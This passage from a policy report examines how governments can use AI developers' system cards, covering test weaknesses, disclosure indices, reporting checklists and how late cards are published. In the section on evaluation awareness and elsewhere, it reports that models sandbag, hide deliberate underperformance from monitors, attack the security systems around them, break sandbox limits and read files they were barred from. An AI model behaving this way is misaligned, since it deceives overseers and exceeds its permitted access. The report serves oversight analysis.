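Safeguards can also change after release. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5, launched in June, so that they blocked about 85 per cent fewer requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the company wanted to stop blocking harmless requests and still barred risky work in fields such as virology. The change may well have been an improvement, but anyone relying on the June card would have had outdated information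 about the product.

OpenAI updates its card to reflect some changes. According to the Astra card's changelog (OpenAI, 2026), the company added results on 22 September from revised alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A government using a copy downloaded on launch day would be missing both additions.

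### Weak elicitation and saturated tests

Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and Anthropic's reasons for giving Opus 5 lighter biology safeguards than Fable 5 show how this could happen. According to thezvi, Anthropic said that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and built overly complicated solutions because it misjudged how much a task required. These limitations are partly habits, and a persistent user might be able to correct them with better instructions or by breaking the work into smaller pieces. The same may be true of Opus 5.5's reliance on abstracts.

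Another problem is that tests become saturated, meaning that models score so highly that the tests can no longer show how much they have improved or whether one is more dangerous than another. Developers then have to build a harder test or rely on judgement. OpenAI built a harder test to replace ExploitBench. thezvi complained that Anthropic's AI research tests for Opus 5 were fully saturated, that the company was relying on "vibes", and that he saw no sign of a fix. The 85 per cent mark Anthropic reported for Opus 5.5 partly answers that complaint, since 55.8 per cent is well below it.

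Saturation can also weaken a worrying result. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could plan and run a covert influence campaign. The model's score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic judged the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people.

Both reasons are fair, but the company knew the people were simulated when it chose the test, and a lower score would probably have counted as reassuring. If a high score cannot show that a model has crossed a threshold, readers have reason to question the test's purpose.

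### Thresholds that the developer can revise

Anthropic changed its definition of the CB-2 threshold when it released Opus 4.8 in May 2026. The old definition covered a model that could significantly help people trying to develop novel weapons. The new one covers only a model that can substitute for scarce, world-leading experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that the change therefore weakens the policy. He notes that Anthropic called the change a "clarification" in the system card but a revision in the policy itself.

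There is a reasonable argument for the change. If expertise is what stops people from developing new weapons, a model that helps with everything else does not change much. A company also learns more about the danger as it tests more models, so it should be able to correct a badly drawn line. Thezvi mainly doubts the premise that expertise is the only obstacle that matters, and thinks help with other parts of the work should count too.

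In June, weeks after the change, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups, yet it placed the model below CB-2. Under the old description, that statement would have looked a lot like an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, although it does not specify help with novel weapons. Someone who compared only the labels from before and after May would have missed the change.

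The August risk report has sections on updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research. Officials who compare cards over time therefore also need to keep old copies of the policy.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. The model might follow rules more carefully than in ordinary use, making it look better behaved than it is. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

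Developers look for this in several ways, including reading the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested or graded and analysing its internal activity, which may reveal something the model has not written down. Anthropic used both methods with Mythos 5.1 and also considered whether the model had held back, or "sandbagged", on tests of dangerous abilities. It found no cases of sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company.

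Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being evaluated, and that this makes its behaviour in real situations harder to predict. The company also said that designing tests that catch every flaw before release is an unsolved problem.

A good score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could have recognised the test. In one test, Anthropic tempted Opus 5.5 to break out of a restricted computer environment. The model tried to cross a boundary in only 1.5 per cent of cases, all of low severity. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of these tests, and Astra never did. The low rates for Opus 5.5 and Astra may reflect real progress, but a model that recognised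 the trap would also have left it alone, and readers cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right.

A clean record of reasoning is weaker evidence of safety for Astra than it was for older models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI's staff told Astra to do badly on purpose and hide it, the model was able to avoid detection. This test did not show that Astra would hide deliberate poor performance on its own initiative, and OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules.

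*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, combines this concern with another. Anthropic judged the behaviour of Opus 4.8 using AI models very similar to it, which might therefore miss the same problems. The critique argues that the card was in places more reassuring than the evidence allowed, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The same issue appears in some of Anthropic's later work. In one hacking test of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 itself decided whether an attack had used the intended flaw.

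Evaluation awareness probably matters less for the CB-2 decision than for claims about good behaviour. The specialists judged Opus 5.5 by the quality of its scientific work, so to mislead them it would have had to hide its ability consistently while they tried to draw it out. Anthropic still acknowledges, as a limitation of its analysis of misbehaving models, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

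### The case for the developers

Developers have a strong reply to much of this criticism, which is that they are in the best position to do the testing. They have the unfinished versions, the helpful-only models, the training records and the staff who know how to get good work out of a particular model. METR's ten days with Opus 5.5 produced a useful second opinion on AI research, but that is not enough time to examine every risk in a system card.

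Their cards also include many unflattering findings. Anthropic disclosed that, without product safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared in its agent tests. The company also reported that Mythos 5.1 had used a flaw in an outside tester's system to read files it was not supposed to see. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misbehaving models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity testing. On the day it launched Astra, OpenAI published its finding that the model had become harder to monitor.

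The Critical designation is perhaps the best example of OpenAI applying its own threshold against its commercial interest. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

Such admissions make deliberate concealment less likely, although a company selling a model still has reasons to interpret unclear results in its own favor. The admissions do less to rule out honest mistakes. Anthropic's staff could report everything they saw in Opus 5.5 and still be wrong about CB-2 if the specialists ran out of time or asked the wrong questions.

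## What system cards include and leave out

A developer can report its tests honestly and still leave out what a foreign official needs to know. Several research groups have measured how much developers disclose, and all found large differences between companies. Few asked whether the published information would help a government decide what to do about a model in its own country.

### The length of the cards

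Some cards have become too long for a busy official to read. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, so the simpler model cards must be much shorter. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to a companion website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*.

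At an assumed speed of 200 words a minute, which is probably fast for technical English, an official would need about two and a half hours to read an average system card and 40 hours, or a full working week, to read the whole collection. This estimate does not include time to look up terms, take notes or compare cards, and an official reading in a second language would need longer.

New cards also arrive quickly. Of the 28 models listed on the Free Systems website, 14 are dated between July and September 2026, which is more than one a week. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models in one week at the start of September. A ministry with one or two people working on AI could read the cards for the few models its citizens use most, but could not keep up with all of them.

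A government could turn to someone else's summary of a system card, but the most thorough summaries are long too. Campsie and colleagues point out that thezvi's reviews of individual cards are often as long as books.

### Few tests in common

An official who reads two system cards may not be able to tell which model is safer. Campsie and colleagues found that developers often run different tests, so two cards can each report many results but have few tests in common. The number of tests reported ranges from a handful to dozens. Some cards mostly cover what the model can do, while others give more space to its safety and behaviour.

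Two developers may also run the same test in different ways. One might let its model reason for longer, use only some of the questions, or give the model better software to work with. A difference of a few points between their scores could come from any of these choices.

Developers often have good reasons to write their own tests, since older ones may no longer cover the risks they worry about or may have become too easy. But each new test makes it harder to compare a model with its predecessors and competitors.

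Some developers have only recently started to publish detailed documentation. According to Campsie and colleagues, Grok 4.6, which xAI released in August 2026, was the first Grok model with extensive documentation. This is an improvement, but officials have no earlier Grok card of similar depth to compare it with.

### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on the same 100 indicators to make comparison easier. Each indicator covers one thing a company could disclose, such as the main sources of its training data. The researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, but they themselves gathered the information for six, including Anthropic and xAI.

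The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed the indicators between the two editions, so the fall doesn't measure how much less companies disclosed. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2025, for example, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used in training.

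This index measures how open a company is about everything from the people who label its data to its carbon emissions, so a ministry should not treat it as a safety ranking. IBM's score does not show that IBM's models are safer than Anthropic's.

The findings about testing are more useful to a government. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to publish many test results but too little detail about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers cannot rule out the kind of contamination that led OpenAI to replace ExploitBench.

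### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to what a safety official would want. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators, based on public information and the companies' survey answers.

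Anthropic ranked first in the AI Safety Index with a C+ overall, and no company received an A in any area, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and F grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute graded the companies higher on information sharing than on risk assessment. Grades for information sharing ranged from B+ to D-. For risk assessment, three companies received the highest grade, a C+, and four received an F. A company can therefore publish a lot about its testing without convincing the reviewers that the testing is good.

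There are three reasons to be careful with these grades. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so a low grade for any of them may partly reflect the missing answers. Mistral also told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Finally, the grades apply to companies, and eWeek warned that they do not certify how safely any individual model performs, which is usually what a ministry has to decide about.

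The institute's indicator sheets give more detail. One from the previous edition, in late 2025, lists which tests for dangerous abilities eight developers had reported for their leading models. Its last column covers tests for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or pursuing hidden goals.

| Developer and model | Chemical and biological | Cyber | Automated AI research | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
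| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned without detail | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" in the Future of Life Institute sheet can stand for very different amounts of reporting. On chemical and biological risk, the sheet cites 12 pages of Anthropic's card, five of OpenAI's, three of Google DeepMind's and one of xAI's. Even Anthropic's section, the longest, covered only biological risk, because the company had not tested Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risk.

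All eight developers have since released newer models or updated their documents, so the table is a poor guide to what they publish now. But it shows the problem for a country where many people use DeepSeek or Qwen. At the end of 2025, its government could read a great deal about dangerous abilities in models from three American companies, but nothing comparable about the Chinese models.

### Empty cells for safety tests

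Some safety tests are public, so any developer could run them and publish the results. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, found that almost all leading developers reported results on well-known tests of ability, such as general knowledge or programming. They reported far fewer results on tests of safety, fairness and other aspects of what Stanford calls responsible AI.

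Most entries in the report's table of such tests were empty, according to AI News. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the tests. GPT-5.2 was the only model with a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

A developer with an empty cell may still have tested for the risk, because Anthropic and OpenAI run many safety tests of their own that a table of shared tests would leave out. But a government can learn only how Claude did from Anthropic's private tests, while a shared test would also let it compare Claude with GPT or Gemini.

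### Indices that disagree

If a procurement officer ranked suppliers by their scores in a transparency index instead of reading their system cards, the ranking could depend heavily on the index chosen. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) put xAI among the best developers, with about 80 per cent of the available points. The company came joint last in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, with 14 out of 100.

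The two indices measure different things. Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 per cent of the points to safety tests and critical risks, and 15 per cent to training data. They also had three language models search for public documents and vote on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. Assessing 50 models this way cost less than $3, but a language model may rate a confident paragraph as detailed when an expert would not.

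They also found that developers use different names for the same kind of information. Five leading developers' documents and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, contained 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. An official looking for the permitted uses of several models would have trouble searching for the right page.

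### STREAM, a checklist for reporting a test

An index gives a company one score, but an official reading a card often needs to know whether to believe one particular test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for this purpose after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It applies to chemical and biological benchmarks, which are tests with a set list of questions or tasks. The 28 items fall into six groups:

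- **Threat:** which danger the test is relevant to, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability, and an example question.
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, and who or what graded the answers.
- **Elicitation:** exactly which version of the model the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and how staff tried to get its best performance.
- **Results:** the scores, how uncertain they are and how many times staff ran the test.
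- **Comparison:** how human experts did on the same test, or another standard if there is no human score.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone disagreed.

Publishing some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave those out of the card, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the card. A government without access would then at least know that someone outside the company had seen the omitted details.

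Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the spring 2025 cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these cards partly because the cards were among the most detailed at the time. In most cases, two of the researchers judged each test separately, and all three then settled disagreements. They sent their results to the companies for comment.

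Between them, the three cards met 16 of the 23 criteria counted, in full or in part. But no single card met nearly that many on any one test. The best-reported test in the Claude Opus 4 card met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in the Gemini card met five of 19. Developers could improve their cards a lot by copying one another's reporting practices.

None of the three cards met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the developer's conclusion. Claude Opus 4's card, for instance, described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without an example question, readers could not know whether the test asked for textbook facts or difficult planning.

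Missing details can change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of practical virology, which suggested that o3 was no more dangerous in this area. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later used the harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent to o1's 35. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but a reader would have needed to know the test well to see why it mattered.

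Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, they found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. The experts took a harder version of one test, so the comparison probably overstates the model's relative performance a little. Still, an official who saw only the company's chart would have learned that Gemini was improving, but not that it was already about as good as the experts.

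### STREAM applied to a later card

A government could use the same checklist itself. Anthropic published its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after the three that Reed and colleagues examined. The Future of Life Institute summary of that card is detailed enough to check several items on biological risk:

- **Relevant danger:** Anthropic reported this. It linked some tests to helping people with little expertise and others to speeding up advanced, state-scale research.
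- **Version tested:** Anthropic ran the final round of tests on the version it released.
- **Safeguards and elicitation:** Anthropic described the tools it gave the model and its use of "helpful-only" versions, though the summary does not show whether the account was complete.
- **Ruling the ability in or out:** Anthropic gave thresholds for this.
- **Comparison:** Anthropic compared the model with people and with other models.

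The summary does not record whether Anthropic included an example question or stated what would have changed its conclusion. An official would have to look for these in the card, and they are worth looking for first because all three earlier cards lacked them.

STREAM would be less helpful for Anthropic's more recent decision to place Claude Opus 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold, because that decision depended on expert red teaming, which the first version of STREAM does not cover. A card could meet every item on the checklist and still give little detail on how many specialists took part, how long they worked or whether they agreed.

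### Complete reports of weak tests

Even a perfect score on a checklist would not show that a test was good. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM assesses the reporting, not the quality of the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Evaluation Cards* that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor".

For example, Anthropic used simulated people to test covert influence campaigns with Mythos 5.1. Publishing every prompt and setting would not have removed that limitation.

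Poor reporting is still the more common problem. Reuel and colleagues built a public tool that gathers about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models from developers, leaderboards and outside evaluators. They found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers.

In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model on the same test, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave about 17 per cent of them.

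For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had published a result. The researchers found 181 sets of scores that several organisations had reported, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, so the gaps do not show that anyone was dishonest. But a government that sees a single score should not assume that another tester would get the same one.

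These figures describe public test results in general, not only system cards. Independent testers also reported on safety tests more often than on most other tests.

Reuel and colleagues interviewed policy specialists who said they had little time to piece together technical details. Their tool therefore has a summary mode that replaces a list of missing settings with a plain sentence, such as a statement that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model. A small ministry could use it to see quickly which scores to question, though the tool's collection is weighted towards tests in English.

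### Performance and refusals in local languages

A health ministry deciding whether clinics may use a chatbot needs to know how well it works in patients' languages and whether it refuses dangerous requests in those languages as reliably as in English. A single refusal rate in a system card does not show this unless the developer also reports which languages it tested.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) warns that a developer's claim to support many languages does not show which ones it tested. It proposes that every report list the languages tested.

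They tried their format on published information about small open models, and in two of their examples the information covered safety or many languages, but not both. For OLMo-2, they found a safety score, but the only language tested was English. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they found tests in 63 languages, including Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese, but no safety results. A Kenyan official could learn that someone had tested the Qwen model in Swahili, but not what it refuses to do in Swahili.

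These are not frontier models, and the companies that make the largest models may do more language testing. But none of the 28 items in STREAM, the main reporting standard, mentions language, so companies can follow it without disclosing that testing. A ministry that wanted to know would have to ask the developer or try the model itself.

### Safeguards on the version sold locally

Governments also need to know whether the product on sale in their country has the safeguards described in the card. Cards cover part of this fairly well. According to the Future of Life Institute sheet, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI ran their final tests for biological risk on the version they released. STREAM also calls for reporting the exact version tested and the safeguards that were on during the test.

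People in one country may use a model through the developer's own app, a cloud company or a local firm's product, and they may not all get the same protection. The STREAM reporting standard has no item on versions sold in particular countries or through particular sellers, so a developer could meet the whole standard without telling the government of Peru or Kenya what protection its citizens get.

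The simplest solution is for a ministry buying a model to require the supplier to state in the contract which version it will provide and which safeguards are on. A regulator concerned about millions of private users can't do this, because it has no contract with the supplier.

### Results after later updates

A card can also go out of date while the product keeps the same name. Mamirov and colleagues write that developers rarely update a model's documents to match changes in its abilities, training or safeguards, and that hospitals, schools and public agencies can't see what has changed between versions. They state this as background and did not measure how often it happens, so it is weaker evidence than their count of section names.

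OpenAI's changelog for the GPT-6 Astra card shows that a developer can do better, though officials still have to remember to check it.

For a ministry that has already bought a model, the most useful disclosure would be a short note after each update, with the results of the main safety tests before and after. This would take minutes to read instead of hours. (Some cards also arrive late or not at all, which is a separate problem.)

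### Behaviour inside other products

Many people will use a frontier model through another product, such as a bank's help desk or a school's homework tool. The company that builds the product may add its own instructions, connect the model to private records or let it act on a user's behalf. The model's developer usually can't test all of these products, and it would be unfair to expect a system card to cover them.

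A system card is only partial evidence about the product. Dhar and colleagues explain that a report on an AI service has to separate evidence about the model from the properties of the service around it, which older formats do not do well. Mamirov and colleagues add that when something goes wrong in a product built from several models and datasets, the relevant information may be scattered across many documents.

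Evidence from actual use could fill some of this gap, but developers publish little of it. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about a group of subjects that included how people use a model after release and what effect it has. An education ministry might learn from a system card how often a model gave harmful answers in a test, but have no way to find out how often it has done so in classrooms.

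### What outsiders can work out from public documents

Public documents can still support serious safety work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines how a developer might lose control of an AI agent that writes its software. It uses system cards, risk reports, safety frameworks and company blog posts to build a model of a typical developer, without claiming that any real company works exactly this way.

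They then applied three methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used one to look for responsibilities missing from the published rules, another to look for ways a safety control could fail, and the third to examine how ordinary working habits could weaken safeguards over time, even if nothing broke.

Companies review much of an agent's work after it has finished, so an order to stop it may come too late. When a developer replaces one model with another, the monitoring may still be tuned to the old one. The published rules named someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could likewise reduce it.

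The researchers had worried that public information would be too thin for their work, but found this was less of a problem than they expected. They had no data on how often alerts came late or how much work each human reviewer had, so they could not confirm that the dangers were real in practice. They also declined to rank the dangers by likelihood or severity, because a ranking based on public documents would have seemed more precise than it was.

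The study by Carlucci and colleagues concerns the inside of an AI company, but a government could apply the same methods to its own plans. A hospital authority, for example, would know things about its hospital that the researchers did not know about the developers, including who checks the model's advice, how busy those people are and who can switch the system off. It could combine this knowledge with the system card's information about the model.

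This works best with a detailed card. The researchers drew on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which publish more about safety than most developers. A ministry that tried the same with a model whose developer had published no safety tests would have to guess how the model behaves.

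## When the documents arrive

A system card's timeliness can be measured by its lag, the publication date minus the model's release date. If a developer releases a model on 2 February and publishes the card on 25 February, the lag is 23 days. A negative lag means officials could read the card before the model was released.

"Available" can refer to four different dates:

- **Internal use:** the developer's own staff start working with the model.
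- **Restricted preview:** selected organisations get it.
- **Public release:** anyone who signs up or pays can use it.
- **Release in the country concerned:** people there can use it, sometimes later than people in the United States.

A government usually cares most about the last date, but the earlier ones matter too. Claude Mythos Preview changed the risk to computer networks everywhere while only selected organisations could use it. A model that its developer is still testing can also reach computers abroad, as Australia discovered in 2026.

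The lag from internal use to publication is the hardest to work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, describes a period of restricted use before more of the company's staff could work with Astra as a coding agent. OpenAI had publicly discussed its internal tests of the model on 7 August, so Astra was running inside the company at least 27 days before outsiders could read the card.

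### Late and missing cards in 2025

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February 2025. Pro subscribers could use it that day. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) came out 23 days later, on 25 February. Willison's *Deep research System Card* (2025) notes that on the same day OpenAI began offering the agent to Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month instead of $200, so the card was on time for the wider release.

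OpenAI explained in the card that it had done rigorous safety testing before the Pro launch. That is reassuring about the testing, but it also means OpenAI had evidence on 2 February that outsiders could not read for another three weeks.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a public preview in late March 2025. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. An AI governance expert quoted by Kahn and Nolan (2025) called the six-page document "meager" and "worrisome".

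In the April card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and said a separate report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". When Google revised the card on 9 May, it dropped the second promise from the introduction. A longer report appeared in late June.

Google was in effect counting from general availability, although the public had been using the preview since March. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its safety commitments. They asked it to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, and to publish its safety reports on a set timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

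At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on their models' risks, with exceptions for sensitive details. They would share those details with their home governments, which for Google meant the United States. The commitments offered most foreign governments only the public reports.

xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025). Eight days later there was still no card, and xAI did not answer questions about whether one existed, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

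xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has a "last updated" date of 20 August, 42 days after the model's launch, though an earlier version may have come out in between. By that date, users had found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI had changed the model's instructions in response.

A developer can also decide that a model does not need a report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 in 2025, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because the company's o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. That may be a reasonable way to set priorities, but a government whose schools had bought GPT-4.1 would have had no report from OpenAI to consult.

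### Lags for eight models

All three companies have since published cards on the day of a launch: xAI for Grok 4.6 in August 2026, Google for Gemini 3.8 Flash in September and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra a day later. California's SB 53 may have helped, because it requires transparency reports at deployment. xAI (2025) states in its December 2025 safety framework that it complies with the law. But it had started publishing cards again before the law took effect, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) came out in November 2025.

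In the table, "first users" means the first people outside the company, whether selected partners or paying subscribers.

| Model | First users | Wide release | Earliest known card | Lag from first users | Lag from wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March 2025 | Late March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks |
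| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 9 July 2025 | Between 17 July and 20 August 2025 | 8 to 42 days | 8 to 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | None | 7 April 2026 | 0 | Not applicable |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 0 | −13 days |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 12 August 2026 | Later, in xAI's consumer apps | 12 August 2026 | 0 | Negative |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 0 | 0 |
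| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 3 September 2026 | Some days later | 3 September 2026 | 0 | Minus a few days |

The table includes the 2025 models because their cards were late, so it cannot show how common late cards were. The 2026 models come from companies that publish a lot, and developers that publish less may still release cards late or not at all.

Some lags are also impossible to reconstruct, because Google DeepMind's list of model cards gives only one date for each model. It now shows Gemini 2.5 Pro as updated on 27 June 2025, so an official consulting it can't see that the first card came out in April, or that it was late. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, and the list shows that its card was last updated on 13 October. The first version may have come out on either date or in between.

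### Why a card published on release day is still late

When a card and a model come out together, officials have to read the card, take advice and agree on what to publish while people are already using the model. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Australia took two days to publish its first notice, Singapore eight, New Zealand 16 and India 19. Ordinary people in those countries could not use that model, but if it had gone on general sale when it was announced, they could have used it for that long before their governments published a notice.

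After a model is released, the public goes without official advice until the card is published and the government has responded to it. At New Zealand's speed, that takes 16 days if the card is published on release day and 39 days if it is published 23 days late, as the Deep Research card was. A warning is one of the quicker decisions, and a ministry that wants to negotiate a contract or restrict a model will usually need longer. Reviews such as the International AI Safety Report can't provide advice in the meantime, because they only cover models that existed when they were written.

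A country would have time to read the documents if new models reached it later than they reached the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in the UK.

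So about nine in ten models reached both the EU and the UK without a delay in which governments there could review them. The GovAI researchers also found that delays had generally become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market, although they gave some models only to selected organisations.

The delays that did occur were not designed to give officials time to study safety evidence. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, most importantly data protection law, and especially its rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused any delay, but their data end before its duties for these models became enforceable in August 2026.

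Delaying a model's app in a region may not delay all access to the model there. Claude 3 Opus was the highest-performing model when it came out, and Anthropic's web app for it reached the EU 71 days after the US. But EU businesses could use the model through the API from the start and build it into their own products, so officials could not assume they had 71 days before people in the EU began using it.

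GovAI's report has not gone through formal peer review. It covers only two markets and leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers. A country that enforces its data protection law less strictly than the EU might see fewer delays, but limited language support caused some of the delays in GovAI's data, and that could affect smaller countries more.

### Whether staged releases create time for review

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, announced a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the updated version it had promised for general release, followed on 9 July. Foreign governments therefore had 13 days to read about the model before their citizens could use it.

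The preview card was useful because it already contained the main conclusions, including that the models did not reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. With 13 days' notice, a government working at the speed of Australia or Singapore could have issued a warning before general release. At New Zealand's speed, the warning would have been three days late, and at India's, six. These comparisons are rough, because officials might work faster with a fixed deadline.

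But officials had no fixed deadline, because on 26 June OpenAI said only that it planned general release "in the coming weeks". OpenAI also revised the card in July, adding to its main points that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. Officials who had finished their advice in June would have had to read the card again and perhaps revise what they had said about safeguards.

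The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported that OpenAI staged the release at the US government's request and told the authorities who its partners were, but did not name them publicly. Foreign governments had the system card, but nothing like the early access of up to 30 days that the president's June order asks developers to give US agencies. OpenAI also said that this level of government access and oversight should not become permanent, so other states can't plan on getting another 13 days.

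They had less time with GPT-6 Astra. On 3 September OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organisations and said that paying users and API customers would get it "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). A few days might be enough to write a short notice, but hardly enough to review a 28,000-word system card.

OpenAI's warning of 7 August was probably more useful, because it gave governments 27 days to prepare before the launch. It gave far less detail than the later card, but enough for governments to ask hospitals and banks to hurry with security updates. A developer could make such a warning more useful by publishing a provisional card with it, although early results may turn out to be wrong.

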